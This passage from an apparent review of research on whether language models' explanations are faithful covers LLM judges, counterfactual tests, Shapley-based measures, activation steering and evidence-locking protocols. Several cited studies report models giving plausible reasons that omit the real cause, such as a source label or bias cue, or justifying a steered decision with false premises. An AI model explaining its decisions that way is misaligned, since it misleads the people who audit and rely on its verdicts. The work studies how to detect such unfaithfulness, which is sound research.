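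These models were explaining decisions that a set of rules had made, so the results don't show whether models can report their own reasons. But they do suggest that an explanation can name a real cause and still leave out what many readers need. If a judge marks a summary down for omitting the conclusion, and would also have marked it down for an invented date, the writer can add the conclusion and still be marked down for the date.

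### Predicting decisions on new inputs

Researchers also test whether an explanation helps people or other models predict a model's behaviour on related inputs, a property called counterfactual simulatability. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, explanations raised the accuracy of predictor models by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the predictors' mistakes.

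Such gains provide information about the model, but they don't show that the stated reason is the true one. If a judge decides by length but gives coverage as its reason, and the two criteria favor the same answer in 80 of 100 new pairs, a reader who believes the explanation will predict 80 verdicts correctly instead of the 50 or so expected from guessing.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system that automates the search for inputs that separate rival explanations. CHIVE collects 30 responses to each of many prompts, and an investigator model looks for surprising behaviour in them. The investigator then edits the prompt, usually 10 to 15 times in the evaluation runs, and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses.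 The error appeared in only 1 of 30 when the investigator renamed the two inputs "a" and "b" and left the arithmetic alone, so the original names had caused the error.

Each investigation produces a written explanation and a set of claims that particular edits change the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues score predictions only against the claims, because many of the written explanations probably miss an important cause. They count a claim as true if the edit moved the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it moved it by at most 15. The false claims are hard to spot because the investigator thought each one worth testing. A full investigation costs about $1 to $2, so checking a sample of a judge's verdicts would be affordable.

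They also trained two models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Both models improved substantially, even on kinds of prompt not seen in training, and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. But a small model trained on data about another small model predicted that model's behaviour as well as the model itself did. Accurate self-prediction therefore doesn't require special access to one's own workings. The measured-influence view doesn't require such access either, since it counts a reason as faithful if it matches what moves the decision, however the model arrived at it.

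Training models to write free-form explanations worked less well. The trained explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they made confident, specific claims about edits, and those claims were often wrong.

CHIVE's test set excludes behaviour with no clear cause, such as a story character's name that changes whenever someone rewords the prompt. When a judge narrowly prefers one of two similar summaries, its verdict may be more like those excluded cases than like the programming error.

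A more direct test is to ask the model for an edit that would reverse its decision and then try the edit. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that Llama 2 and Mistral produced such edits consistently well only when classifying the sentiment of film reviews. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), success rose with model size, with a correlation of 0.87. Rewriting the whole text would also reverse many decisions, so the study checked that the edited texts stayed close to the originals.

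*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that existing faithfulness tests don't suit explanations of this kind, because a model can give different answers and reasons each time it sees the same input. This is a good reason to distrust a test that compares one run before an edit with one run after it. The objection is weaker against tests that sample many responses, such as Matton and colleagues' with 50 per question or CHIVE's with 30. The paper also notes that asking for an explanation can change a model's performance. An experimenter should therefore include that request in every run, as Matton and colleagues do, and not apply the result to a judge that returns only scores.

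The tests give conflicting results on whether larger models explain themselves more faithfully. The word-insertion and self-editing tests found steady improvement, while *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found no clear relationship with size above a modest level of capability. Differences between the tasks may partly explain the conflict. Siegel and colleagues (2025) point out that, on ordinary commonsense questions, an accurate model's true reasons are probably also plausible to people. In the nursing example, people would reject the true reason, and the explanations never mentioned it.

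## The view that the evidence must come from inside the model

Tests that swap cues, plant hints or edit single features change what a model reads and record what it writes. Some researchers argue that such tests can't establish faithfulness, because a faithful explanation describes how the model reached its decision and the tests don't examine what happens inside the model as it decides. They say the tests measure self-consistency, meaning how well a model's answers and explanations fit together.

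### Same behaviour, different computation

Suppose two judges always prefer the summary with fuller coverage and always give coverage as the reason. The first compares coverage once and uses the result for both its verdict and its explanation. The second compares coverage twice, using one mechanism to reach the verdict and a separate one to write the explanation. The judges give the same output for every input, so editing the summaries cannot distinguish them.

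The two judges could behave differently later. If further training makes the second judge's verdicts depend on length but doesn't change its explanation mechanism, it will keep citing coverage. Its earlier explanations were correct only because its verdict and explanation mechanisms happened to agree.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) make a similar argument in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. They accept Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, which refers to the model's reasoning process, and point out that the usual tests don't examine that process. They consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model may produce its answer and its explanation through pathways that share no parameters.

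They add that a pass is always provisional, since the next edit might expose an inconsistency. They compare the usual tests to a police officer who questions a suspect for hours, and a test of the model's internals to a lie detector, which reads signs that are harder to suppress. Their position may have the same weakness as a lie detector, because somebody has to interpret the readings.

Their empirical evidence is that existing tests give conflicting results. They ran the tests on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. On one task, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2 scored 0% on three tests and 100% on two others because it ignored the edits. Some of this spread is expected because some tests examine explanations written after the answer and others examine reasoning written before it. But Llama's results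 still ranged from 1% to 58% on the tests of reasoning written before the answer. These tests can't all be measuring the same thing, although one of them could still be measuring faithfulness.

### Comparing which inputs matter

Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure of their own, CC-SHAP, which compares the parts of the input that contribute to an answer with the parts that contribute to its explanation. It uses Shapley values. The Shapley value φ_j of an input token j (a word or part of a word) is the average change in the output's probability when that token joins a subset of the other tokens. With p tokens there are 2^p subsets, so they estimate the values from a random sample of 2p + 1. They then convert each value to a ratio,

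r_j = φ_j / sum of |φ_i| over all input tokens,

which is negative for tokens that lower the probability. For an explanation, they compute these ratios for every token the model writes and average them. CC-SHAP is the cosine between the ratios for the answer and the ratios for the explanation, so it runs from −1 to 1.

With invented numbers for a judge, and the input grouped into three parts, the calculation looks like this.

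| Part of the input | Contribution to the verdict | Contribution to the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| label on Summary 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| text of Summary 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| text of Summary 2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

The cosine is 0.46. This low score correctly signals that the label mattered more to the verdict than to the explanation.

Now suppose the label also drives the explanation, by leading the judge to call Summary 1 "polished". The two columns could then be identical and CC-SHAP would be 1, although the explanation never mentions the label and gives a false reason. The measure depends on which inputs produced the explanation, not on what the explanation claims. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2025) make a similar objection to such methods in *NeuroFaith*.

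CC-SHAP was usually close to zero in the experiments. For explanations written after the answer on the task above, the averages ranged from −0.11 to 0.18. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral generally scored higher than the base versions, and scores had no clear relationship with model size. Estimating Shapley values from so few subsets may itself pull the cosine toward zero.

Parcalabescu and Frank call CC-SHAP a measure of self-consistency. They say it comes a step closer to the model's workings, but they don't claim to have solved the problem they describe. The step is small because the method still masks parts of the input and reads the output probabilities.

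### Faithful to what, and within what margin

Madsen and colleagues offer a definition that covers both changes to the input and changes inside the model. It applies to attributions, which assign each word or concept a number for its contribution to an output. An attribution is faithful relative to a particular model, a family of interventions and a tolerance ξ if it meets two conditions:

- Agreement: the attribution predicts the effect of each intervention to within ξ. In symbols, |Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ. Here ℓ is the output's logit, the raw score that a model converts into a probability, Δℓ is the measured change in it, and Δ̂ℓ is the change that the attribution alone predicts.
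- Validity: the model's training has prepared it for the altered states, as training on masked text does for masked words. For an edited activation, this means that the new value stays within the range observed in training.

Suppose an attribution assigns coverage a contribution of 1.2 to the logit for Summary 1, and ξ is 0.2. If removing the coverage signal from the activations lowers the logit by 1.1, the attribution is consistent with that intervention. A fall of 0.3 would refute it.

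A claim that an attribution is faithful is incomplete unless it specifies the family of interventions as well as the tolerance. Suppose the earlier judge, which needs only a conclusion or a clear structure to choose A, sees an A that has both, and that removing both would lower A's logit by 2 points. If the family contains only single removals, which change nothing, an attribution that gives each feature zero is exactly right. If it also contains the joint removal, the smallest tolerance that an attribution can satisfy by adding up contributions is 2/3, achieved by giving each feature 2/3.

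These two conditions don't require access to the model's internals, since masking a word is an allowed intervention. The requirement for internal access comes from a stronger property, which Madsen and colleagues call inherent interpretability. One of its conditions, nativeness, requires the variables in the attribution to be part of the computation that produces the output. Of the two coverage judges, only the first satisfies nativeness, because the comparison behind the second judge's explanation plays no part in its verdict.

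Their own model, Steerling-8B, meets the agreement condition exactly for its concepts, because its architecture makes each logit a sum of concept contributions plus a remainder. A purpose-built model can therefore satisfy the condition for numerical attributions. A judge's written explanation, such as "Summary 1 covers more", is harder to test because it contains no number. An investigator must first turn it into a prediction and choose whether that prediction is about necessity or sufficiency.

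### A check that could refute the explanation

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, instead require that any check on an explanation be able to refute it. They criticize a method that translates a model's activations into English. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, another copy reconstructs the activation from the description, and training rewards reconstructions that are close to the original.

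They argue that a close match shows only that the description picks out the right activation. Suppose the description is that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and represents the model's decision to soften bad news. The first half may be enough to rebuild the activation, so the second half could be false with little or no effect on the score. Fluent descriptions of a model's internals can therefore be false, just as a judge's fluent reasons can.

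Their example of a proper check comes from work by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) on Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answers Austin. The proposed explanation is that it first represents Texas. The researchers suppressed the Texas feature and substituted one for California, and the model answered Sacramento. If the Texas feature had played no part in the original answer, replacing it should not have changed the answer.

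The demand has a precedent in a test that Šekrst and Geld credit to Adebayo and colleagues (2018). An experimenter replaces a model's trained weights with random ones and runs the explanation method again. If the explanation stays the same, it can't depend on anything the model learned.

That test wouldn't be useful for a judge's written reasons, because a judge with random weights would write gibberish. A rough substitute would be to give the texts and the verdict to an unrelated model and ask it to defend the verdict. If its defence is much the same as the judge's explanation, that explanation is little evidence of how the judge decided, though it may still be true.

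When a judge runs at temperature 0 and no cues vary, every explanation passes Equation 1, so the equation fails the demand. But many behavioural tests meet it. For example, swapping the genders of the two nursing candidates refuted explanations that cited only age and skills as the deciding factors. The demand is a good reason to reject tests that every explanation passes, but a weaker reason to require access to the model's internals.

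### Erasing the concepts that an explanation cites

Bhan and colleagues compare stated reasons with interventions on activations directly. Their models classified news articles and legal documents and then explained each answer. The method has four steps:

1. For each concept on a fixed list, the experimenters average the model's activations over texts that contain the concept and over texts that don't. The difference between the averages is a vector that stands for the concept.
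2. Another language model reads the explanation and picks out the concepts it cites from the list.
3. The experimenters subtract each cited concept's vector from the activations, at strengths from 0 to 1, and fit a straight line to the resulting probability of the original answer.
4. The faithfulness score is the share of cited concepts that turn out to matter, with slopes that aren't statistically significant counting as zero.

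The table gives the average score as a percentage.

| Model | News, right answer | News, wrong answer | Legal, right answer | Legal, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.6 | 65.1 | 58.9 | 40.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.0 | 92.3 | 56.0 | 58.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 74.0 | 72.4 | 53.0 | 31.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.6 | 84.1 | 94.8 | 84.4 |

Explanations of right answers usually scored higher than explanations of wrong ones, and model size made no consistent difference. In the largest Gemma model's explanations of its correct legal classifications, about half of the concepts cited had no detectable influence of the required kind. This is direct evidence that some of the stated reasons played no part in the decision.

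The score covers only the concepts that an explanation cites, so it misses important omissions. An explanation that names one of the three concepts that drove a classification scores 100%. A judge that cites coverage, which mattered a little, and omits a label, which mattered a lot, would also score 100%. High scores are also hard to interpret without knowing how often erasing an *uncited* concept would have mattered. The published formula also seems to have its sign reversed, because it counts positive slopes, while erasing a concept that supports an answer should lower the answer's probability and give a negative slope.

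Bhan and colleagues also tested questions that require an intermediate step, such as the home country of the director of *Persona*. They checked whether they could decode the intermediate name in the explanation, here Ingmar Bergman, from the activations. With Gemma 2 27B, they could do so for 68.8% of explanations of right answers. Decoding is weaker evidence than erasure because, as Madsen and colleagues point out, a model can contain information that it doesn't use.

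Bhan and colleagues compared their faithfulness test with two older kinds, and theirs did better in six of nine settings, which is not a decisive advantage.

### Steering a judge's scores

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) intervened on the activations of language-model judges. The judges scored answers to 4,500 questions from 1 to 10, with and without seven kinds of surface cue. Adding a note claiming that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average score by 1.56 points from a baseline of 5.84. A note claiming that 92% had found it helpful also lowered the score, by about 0.46 points.

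To find out what such cues do inside a judge, Xu and colleagues collected cases in which a cue had moved the score by at least two points. They compared the judge's activations with and without the cue and extracted a direction that summarized the difference. They then tried three interventions with negative cues:

- Adding the direction to the activations for an answer with no cue reproduced the biased scoring.
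- Subtracting it from the activations for an answer with the cue brought the score back to near its original level.
- Adding a random direction of the same size had an effect at least ten times smaller.

Using the direction for a different cue had 40% to 50% of the effect of using the matching direction. The directions therefore overlap, and part of what they capture may be a general tendency to give lower scores. Xu and colleagues claim that moving the activations along a cue's direction is sufficient to change the scores, but they leave open whether real cues act only through that direction.

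These experiments measure scores, but an investigator could extend the method to a judge that gives reasons. If subtracting the direction for reviewers' opinions reversed a verdict, and the explanation mentioned only accuracy, the explanation would have left out something that affected the verdict. But if the investigator already knows about the cue, deleting the note from the prompt is simpler and leads to the same conclusion.

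The internal method is more useful when nobody can rerun the judge without the cue. Xu and colleagues used activations to predict which answers would lose at least a point because of a cue. On three held-out benchmarks, the predictions reached an AUROC of 0.82, against 0.63 for a language model that read only the text. An operator could use these predictions to decide which verdicts to check by hand.

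### The list of features returns

Activations are long lists of numbers without labels such as "coverage" or "fluency". To compare an activation with a stated reason, someone has to work out which patterns correspond to which features of the texts. Bhan and colleagues need a predefined list of concepts and texts labelled for each one. If the list omits the feature that decided the verdict, erasing the listed concepts one by one won't reveal it, so an incomplete list is as much of a problem here as it was for equation 1.

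Correlated features are a problem here too. Fuller summaries tend to be longer, so the average difference between activations for fuller and thinner summaries will partly reflect length. Erasing that "coverage" vector would affect the verdicts of a judge that decides by length, so its false claim to have decided by coverage would look faithful. Separating the two features requires summaries that differ in coverage but not in length, which a purely behavioural test also needs.

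An activation can also fit several descriptions. Šekrst and Geld imagine a state that becomes active whenever a prompt mentions Dallas, Houston or El Paso. It might represent Texas, those three cities, or large cities in the southern United States. Interventions can rule out some of these readings, but only ones that someone has thought of and that predict different results.

Internal evidence lets an investigator test whether a particular state inside the model affects the verdict, which editing the input tests only indirectly. The investigator must still judge what counts as a feature.

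There is some evidence that the two approaches overlap in practice. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning that models write before they answer. For the behavioural measures, they altered the written reasoning, for instance by cutting it short or inserting a mistake. For the internal measure, they altered the model's weights to make it unlearn the knowledge in a reasoning step, then checked whether the answer changed. They trained three models to do well on one measure at a time and tested them on the others.

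Training on a behavioural measure improved the internal one in 40 of 48 settings, and training on the internal measure improved behavioural ones in 47 of 55. Training on one behavioural measure improved another, which altered the reasoning in a different way, in only 96 of 144. The behavioural measures thus transferred to the internal measure more reliably than to one another, which counts against treating behavioural tests as one group and internal tests as another. However, the gains were small. On one dataset, the best behavioural target raised the internal measure by about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing weights is also a different intervention from changing activations, and a judge's post-hoc reasons may behave differently from reasoning that precedes an answer.

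How much internal evidence a reader needs depends on how they will use the explanation. Someone who wants to predict which summary a judge will prefer can treat the two coverage judges as the same, since every prediction about one holds for the other. In Sun's terms, the explanation has utility for that person whichever mechanism produced it. But an auditor who must decide whether the explanations will stay reliable after further training has a reason to care about the mechanism.

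The choice of evidence also depends on access to the model. Xu and colleagues tested seven judges for bias but analysed the activations of only three, all open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Someone who uses a judge through a company's interface usually sees only its text and perhaps some output probabilities, so they have to rely on its behaviour to check it unless the company lets them inspect the model.

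## Whether writing the evidence first makes the explanation faithful

Making a judge write down its evidence before its verdict may be a simple remedy for post-hoc explanations, and it requires no access to the model's internals. Tapwal and colleagues tested an evidence-locking protocol called Proof-Before-Preference and report that it reduces post-hoc rationalization. The protocol made verdicts far more stable when labels changed, but it is harder to establish that it made the explanations faithful, partly because the judge called most of the pairs ties.

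### The two protocols

Tapwal and colleagues compared the direct judge with two alternatives. In criterion-guided judging, the judge considers accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before it decides. Their methodology section describes a score for each criterion and a weighted sum that determines the ranking. But the prompt they print only lists the four criteria, asks which summary is better overall, and puts the verdict before an explanation of two to four sentences, with no request for notes or scores. If they used this prompt as printed, the criterion-guided judge explained itself after the verdict, as the direct judge did, and differed only in having a list of criteria.

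Proof-Before-Preference has three steps:

1. The judge writes a short note on each summary for each criterion, quoting or citing the passages that support it. It may not give a verdict yet, and it can't edit the notes later.
2. Using only the notes, it gives each summary a score from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
3. It adds up the scores, ranks the summaries, and writes a one-sentence justification that refers to the notes.

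The printed prompt combines these steps and includes the document, both summaries and their labels, so the judge sees the labels while it writes its notes. It may still see the labels and summaries when it scores, in which case the "lock" is only an instruction to disregard them. The prompt's output format has fields for a verdict and an explanation but none for the notes. The paper describes the steps as separate turns, so the software may have divided the prompt, but the published version doesn't show how.

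### Results with labels

The table gives the number of comparisons, out of 1,000, in which each judge chose Summary 1, declared a tie, or chose Summary 2. (One row of the published counts, Mistral's locked verdicts without labels, adds up to 1,005.)

| Judge | Criterion-guided, no labels | Criterion-guided, Truth | Locked, no labels | Locked, Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 97 / 840 / 63 | 680 / 215 / 105 | 34 / 937 / 29 | 39 / 925 / 36 |
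| Llama-3.1-8B | 110 / 804 / 86 | 660 / 198 / 142 | 37 / 924 / 39 | 42 / 920 / 38 |
| Mistral-7B | 206 / 710 / 84 | 920 / 76 / 4 | 93 / 824 / 88 | 90 / 825 / 85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 168 / 728 / 104 | 867 / 103 / 30 | 58 / 885 / 57 | 68 / 872 / 60 |
| Zephyr-7B | 142 / 735 / 123 | 805 / 128 / 67 | 50 / 897 / 53 | 51 / 895 / 54 |

Under the Truth labels, Summary 1's share of verdicts rose by up to 0.714 with the criterion-guided judge and by up to 0.010 with the locked judge. For the direct judge, Tapwal and colleagues report a rise of up to 0.509, but the published counts support no more than 0.490. They conclude that criterion-guided judging is the most susceptible to labels and evidence locking the least.

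The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is weak. The direct judge never declared ties, so Summary 1 could gain only about 50 points, and it reached that limit with three of the five models. The criterion-guided judge started with 71% to 84% ties, which left Summary 1 much more room to gain. A fairer comparison counts a tie as half a win for each summary. Summary 1's share then rises by 25 to 40 points for the criterion-guided judge and 29 to 49 for the direct judge. The criterion-guided judge shifts less for every model except Qwen.

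Labels affected the criterion-guided judge mainly by breaking ties. Gemma's ties fell from 840 to 215, and 583 of the 625 newly decided comparisons went to Summary 1. Swapping the labels barely changed the result. For every model, the number of wins for Summary 1 differed by at most 22 between Truth and Flip. As with the direct judge, it is therefore unclear whether the labels' content mattered or only their presence.

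After seeing corrected labels, the direct judge changed 76% to 85% of its verdicts, the criterion-guided judge 76% to 82%, and the locked judge 5% to 22%. The 22% was Gemma's, which is surprising because its locked judge named a winner in only 77 of 1,000 comparisons under the Flip labels. If the revision test started from those verdicts, at least 143 of the 220 changes turned a tie into a preference. Locking therefore didn't fully protect Gemma's verdicts from either the corrected labels or the request to reconsider.

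### Results with padding and a confident tone

The tests that padded one summary or made its tone more assertive gave a similar ordering. The table shows the range across the five models.

| Measure | Direct | Criterion-guided | Locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding: verdicts shifted toward the padded summary | 4–11% | 9–14% | 0–2% |
| Padding: explanation drift | 0.14–0.18 | 0.22–0.28 | 0.08–0.11 |
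| Padding: explanations that match the cue | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |
| Tone: verdicts shifted toward the confident summary | 4–11% | 8–14% | 0–2% |
| Tone: explanation drift | 0.13–0.18 | 0.22–0.28 | 0.08–0.11 |
| Tone: explanations that match the cue | 48–67% | 50–70% | 18–26% |

These results are the best evidence in the paper on the locked judge's explanations, because the paper's discussion of drift under labels doesn't separate the three protocols. The locked judge's explanations changed least, but they also had the least room to change, since it writes one sentence that must refer to its notes, while the other judges write two to four sentences in their own words. Drift is also measured only when the verdict stays the same, and for the locked judge most of those verdicts are probably ties, with no winner to justify.

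The small shift toward padded summaries is also hard to interpret, because the locked judge scores conciseness. At most 18% of the movement in its verdicts went to the padded summary, and the rest went to ties or to the shorter one. Favoring the shorter summary would be a sensible response to padding, but the paper doesn't report how much of the movement went that way.

### What the ties can explain

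Without labels, the locked judge declared a tie in 82% to 94% of comparisons. It may have been right, since both human annotators judged more than 90 of the 100 pairs they checked to be ties. But Tapwal and colleagues don't report whether the judge and the annotators agreed on which pairs weren't ties, which would be better evidence of good judgment than similar rates of ties.

A program that answered "tie" every time without reading anything would score perfectly on all the verdict measures. Labels would never change its verdicts, it would never revise them, it would call every equal pair a tie, and its neutrality deviation would be zero because ties shrink that measure. Ties also lowered Gemma's reported deviation under the locked protocol to 0.005, although the verdicts that named a winner split 34:29, about as unevenly as its 540:460 split as a direct judge (0.079 against 0.080). With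 only 63 such verdicts, the imbalance could easily be chance, but the lower deviation isn't evidence that those verdicts were more neutral.

However, the ties don't fully explain the locked judge's stability. The criterion-guided judge also gave mostly ties without labels, but it replaced most of them with a winner when labels were added, while the locked judge kept its ties. When the locked judge picked a winner, the labels had no visible effect. Across all five models, Summary 1 won 272 of 538 such verdicts without labels (50.6%) and 290 of 563 with the Truth labels (51.5%).

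Something in the locked protocol therefore makes verdicts less sensitive to labels, but it may not be the notes. Coarse scores easily add up to ties. If the judge gives whole-number scores, and the two summaries' scores differ on any given criterion in only 3% of pairs, about 89% of pairs will have identical scores on all four criteria. Testing a judge that scores each criterion without writing notes would show how much of the stability comes from the scoring alone.

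It would also help to test the locked judge on pairs of clearly unequal quality, where it should prefer one summary. The comparisons between language-model and extractive summaries include such pairs, but the paper doesn't name the protocol used for them. The results contain no ties, which suggests that they came from the direct judge. It's therefore unclear whether a locked judge can still recognize a better summary.

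### A lock that the judge can't ignore

*Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (Singh, 2026) tested locking on 1,500 unequal pairs, in each of which people preferred one answer, and enforced the lock by using separate calls. In the first call, the model read a question and two answers and recorded evidence about each without naming a winner. In the second, it saw only that record and chose A, B or a tie. A "pointwise" version assessed each answer in a separate call and then compared the two assessments. The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025.

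For comparison, a standard judge compared the answers directly, and a "structured" judge listed criteria and evidence but still had access to the answers when it chose. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that agreed with the human preference. The last column gives how often a separate model judged that Claude's explanation identified the criterion that people had found decisive.

| Protocol | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude named the decisive criterion |
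|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.3 | 75.8 | 73.4 |
| Structured | 76.0 | 75.6 | 72.1 |
| Evidence lock | 71.7 | 70.0 | 65.2 |
| Pointwise lock | 67.3 | 69.2 | 62.1 |

Asking for evidence made little difference, but evidence locking, which makes the evidence record the only input to the verdict, lowered agreement by 4.3 points for Claude and 5.6 for GPT-5. Locking did worse than standard judging for both models on all three datasets. The record evidently omitted or distorted something the judge needed. Every pair had a preferred answer, so a tie counted as an error. If locking made ties more common, as it did for Tapwal and colleagues, some of the lost agreement would be ties rather than wrong choices, but Singh doesn't report the number of ties.

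Locking also made the verdicts less stable when the answers changed places. The share of pairs whose verdict changed was roughly double that under structured judging, rising from about 9% to 19% for Claude and from 8% to 16% for GPT-5. Part of the increase may be noise, because neither model accepts temperature 0 when its reasoning mode is on, and a locked verdict involves two rounds of sampling instead of one. Singh didn't repeat the calls with the answers in the same order, which would have measured that noise. He acknowledges that the protocol changes several things at once, by adding a call, freezing the record and removing the answers, so the experiment can't isolate which of them made the results worse.

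The results are a reason to let the judge consult its notes and the texts together. Requiring evidence also helped in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026), whose system fixes the rubric in advance and ties each judgment to supporting text. Removing either feature lowered scoring performance, but a judge can score better without giving more faithful reasons for its scores.

### What a lock guarantees

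Let n stand for the notes. A lock is meant to ensure that the texts can affect the verdict only through the notes:

Pr(r | n, X) = Pr(r | n).

This is the sufficiency condition, with the notes as the explanation. Singh's second call satisfies it by construction, because the texts never reach it. Equation 1, with the notes as the explanation, instead requires

Pr(r | X, n) = Pr(r | X).

If both conditions hold, then Pr(r | n) = Pr(r | X) for any notes the judge might write about those texts, so every possible set of notes must lead to the same verdict probabilities. A judge that samples its notes will often fail this requirement. Suppose that, for one pair of summaries, its notes favour A in 60% of runs and B in 40%, and that it always follows its notes. Sufficiency holds exactly, but equation 1 fails by 0.97 bits, because the probability of A given the texts is 0.6 and reading the notes changes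 it to 1 or 0. This failure is not evidence of dishonesty, since the notes contain everything the final step used.

At temperature 0, if no cues change, the texts determine the notes and the notes determine the verdict, so both conditions hold even if the notes are false.

Sufficiency doesn't protect the notes from outside influence either. Suppose a label crediting summary A to a language model raises the share of runs whose notes favour A from 60% to 90%. The final step still receives only the notes, so sufficiency holds, but the label has raised the probability of a verdict for A from 0.6 to 0.9. Because every note is about the summaries, the reader would find well-supported remarks on coverage and fluency and no mention of the label.

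Hiding the labels while the judge writes its notes would fix this, but someone who can do that can usually hide them for the whole procedure, so locking the notes isn't needed to keep the labels out. Locking could be more useful against cues such as padding, which can't be removed without editing the text. Even then, the judge reads the padding when it writes the notes. A judge biased toward long summaries might write that the longer one has better coverage and then score it faithfully from that note.

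A real lock on the notes makes them a cause of the verdict, which a post-hoc explanation can't be. An auditor can trace A's higher score to particular notes and check the quotations against the source. But the auditor still doesn't know why the judge chose those passages over others, and that choice may have determined the verdict.

### Writing first and deciding first

Judges seem to give more consistent verdicts when they explain first. In the main experiments of *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges were asked for a detailed explanation before the verdict. When the prompt required a verdict with no explanation, their consistency fell widely on both the easier and harder test sets. This is a good reason to ask for explanations first, but the experiment did not test whether the explanations were true.

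Singh points out that the order in which a model writes its evidence and verdict doesn't show which it settled on first. Experiments on models' activations support him. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations of reasoning models to predict whether a model would call an external tool. In some cases, it predicted the decision before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers pushed the activations along the direction that encoded the decision, the model's behaviour flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The model often justified the new decision in its written reasoning.

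*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports a similar result for question answering. The final answer could be decoded from the model's activations before the written reasoning began, and steering those activations could change the answer. When a model was steered toward a wrong answer, its reasoning sometimes relied on false premises, sometimes reached a conclusion that didn't follow, and often did both.

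Neither experiment involved judges, but they show that a model can settle on an answer and then write what looks like the reasoning that led to it. A judge could likewise lean toward Summary 1 as soon as it has read both summaries, then fill its notes with passages that favour it. An investigator with access to the model's activations could test this by trying to predict the verdict from them before the model writes its first note.

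*Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026) asked two open models to classify texts and copy out one to three short passages as evidence. One prompt asked for the label, then the evidence, then an explanation. Another put the explanation before the evidence. The paper's appendix gives an average overlap of 0.87 between the passages selected under the two prompts, where 1 means identical selections, although its main text gives 0.78. Masking the cited passages changed the label almost equally often under both prompts, with rates differing by at most 0.008.

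Both prompts asked for the label first, so the experiment shows that the order of evidence and explanation hardly matters once the model has given its label. It doesn't test evidence written before the label, which locking requires.

Banerjee and colleagues also report a result that bears more closely on locking. They gave the models inputs in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali, and asked for the explanation either in the same language or in English. The models always copied the evidence in the original language and, in the main experiments, before the explanation. Asking for an English explanation still changed which passages they chose. In all 24 combinations of task, language and model, masking the chosen passages changed the label less often when the explanation was requested in English. For Qwen2.5-7B checking facts in Hindi, the rate fell from 0.579 to 0.101, while accuracy fell by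 less than 0.01. The instruction about the explanation affected the evidence written before it because the models read the whole prompt before writing anything. A source label in the prompt could influence a judge's notes in the same way.

### Contradicting the explanation

Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FaithLM*, propose a test that works whichever part comes first. They hold that if an explanation is faithful, contradicting it should change the model's prediction. With f(X) for the model's output on input X and ¬e for a statement that contradicts the explanation e, the score is

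S = f(X) − f(X | ¬e).

An earlier version, *FaithLM* (2024), gives the example of a model asked whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer. The model answers no, and the explanation is that similar poles push each other away. When the prompt adds the opposite claim, that similar poles pull each other closer, the model answers yes, so the explanation counts as faithful. In this method, the explanation comes after the answer, and another language model may write it.

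The test can catch the judge that passed both equation 1 and cue invariance by choosing the longer summary and attributing the choice to coverage. Adding "Summary B covers more than Summary A" to the prompt wouldn't change that judge's verdict, so its score would be zero. If the added sentence lowered a different judge's probability of choosing A from 0.9 to 0.3, that judge's score would be 0.6.

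A high score is harder to interpret, because a model may accept whatever its prompt says. In the magnet example, the added sentence almost states the new answer, and a model might accept it even if it had originally answered from memory without considering how poles behave. Chuang and colleagues offer a theoretical argument that their score is a sound estimator of faithfulness, but a judge's deference to its prompt would still need checking. An experimenter could do this by contradicting a reason that the judge didn't give. If "Summary B reads better than Summary A" moved the verdict as much as the sentence about coverage, the score would mostly reflect the judge's tendency to defer.

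The method also uses the score to improve explanations. In the 2024 version, a language model writes new explanations based on its earlier ones and their scores, until a contradiction reverses the answer or the attempts run out. This search favours explanations whose contradictions are persuasive, and those don't necessarily describe how the model reached its answer. Anyone who optimized a judge's explanations this way would need a separate test, such as editing the summaries themselves, to check whether the explanations had become more faithful.

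An investigator could use the same idea to test locked notes directly by changing one note from "covers the main findings" to "omits the main findings", leaving the summaries in view, and asking the judge to score again. If the completeness score stayed the same, the judge would be scoring from the summaries or the labels despite its instructions. If the score fell, that would show the judge had used the note, but the investigator would still have to alter the summaries to learn what led the judge to write it. Tapwal and colleagues report no test of this kind.
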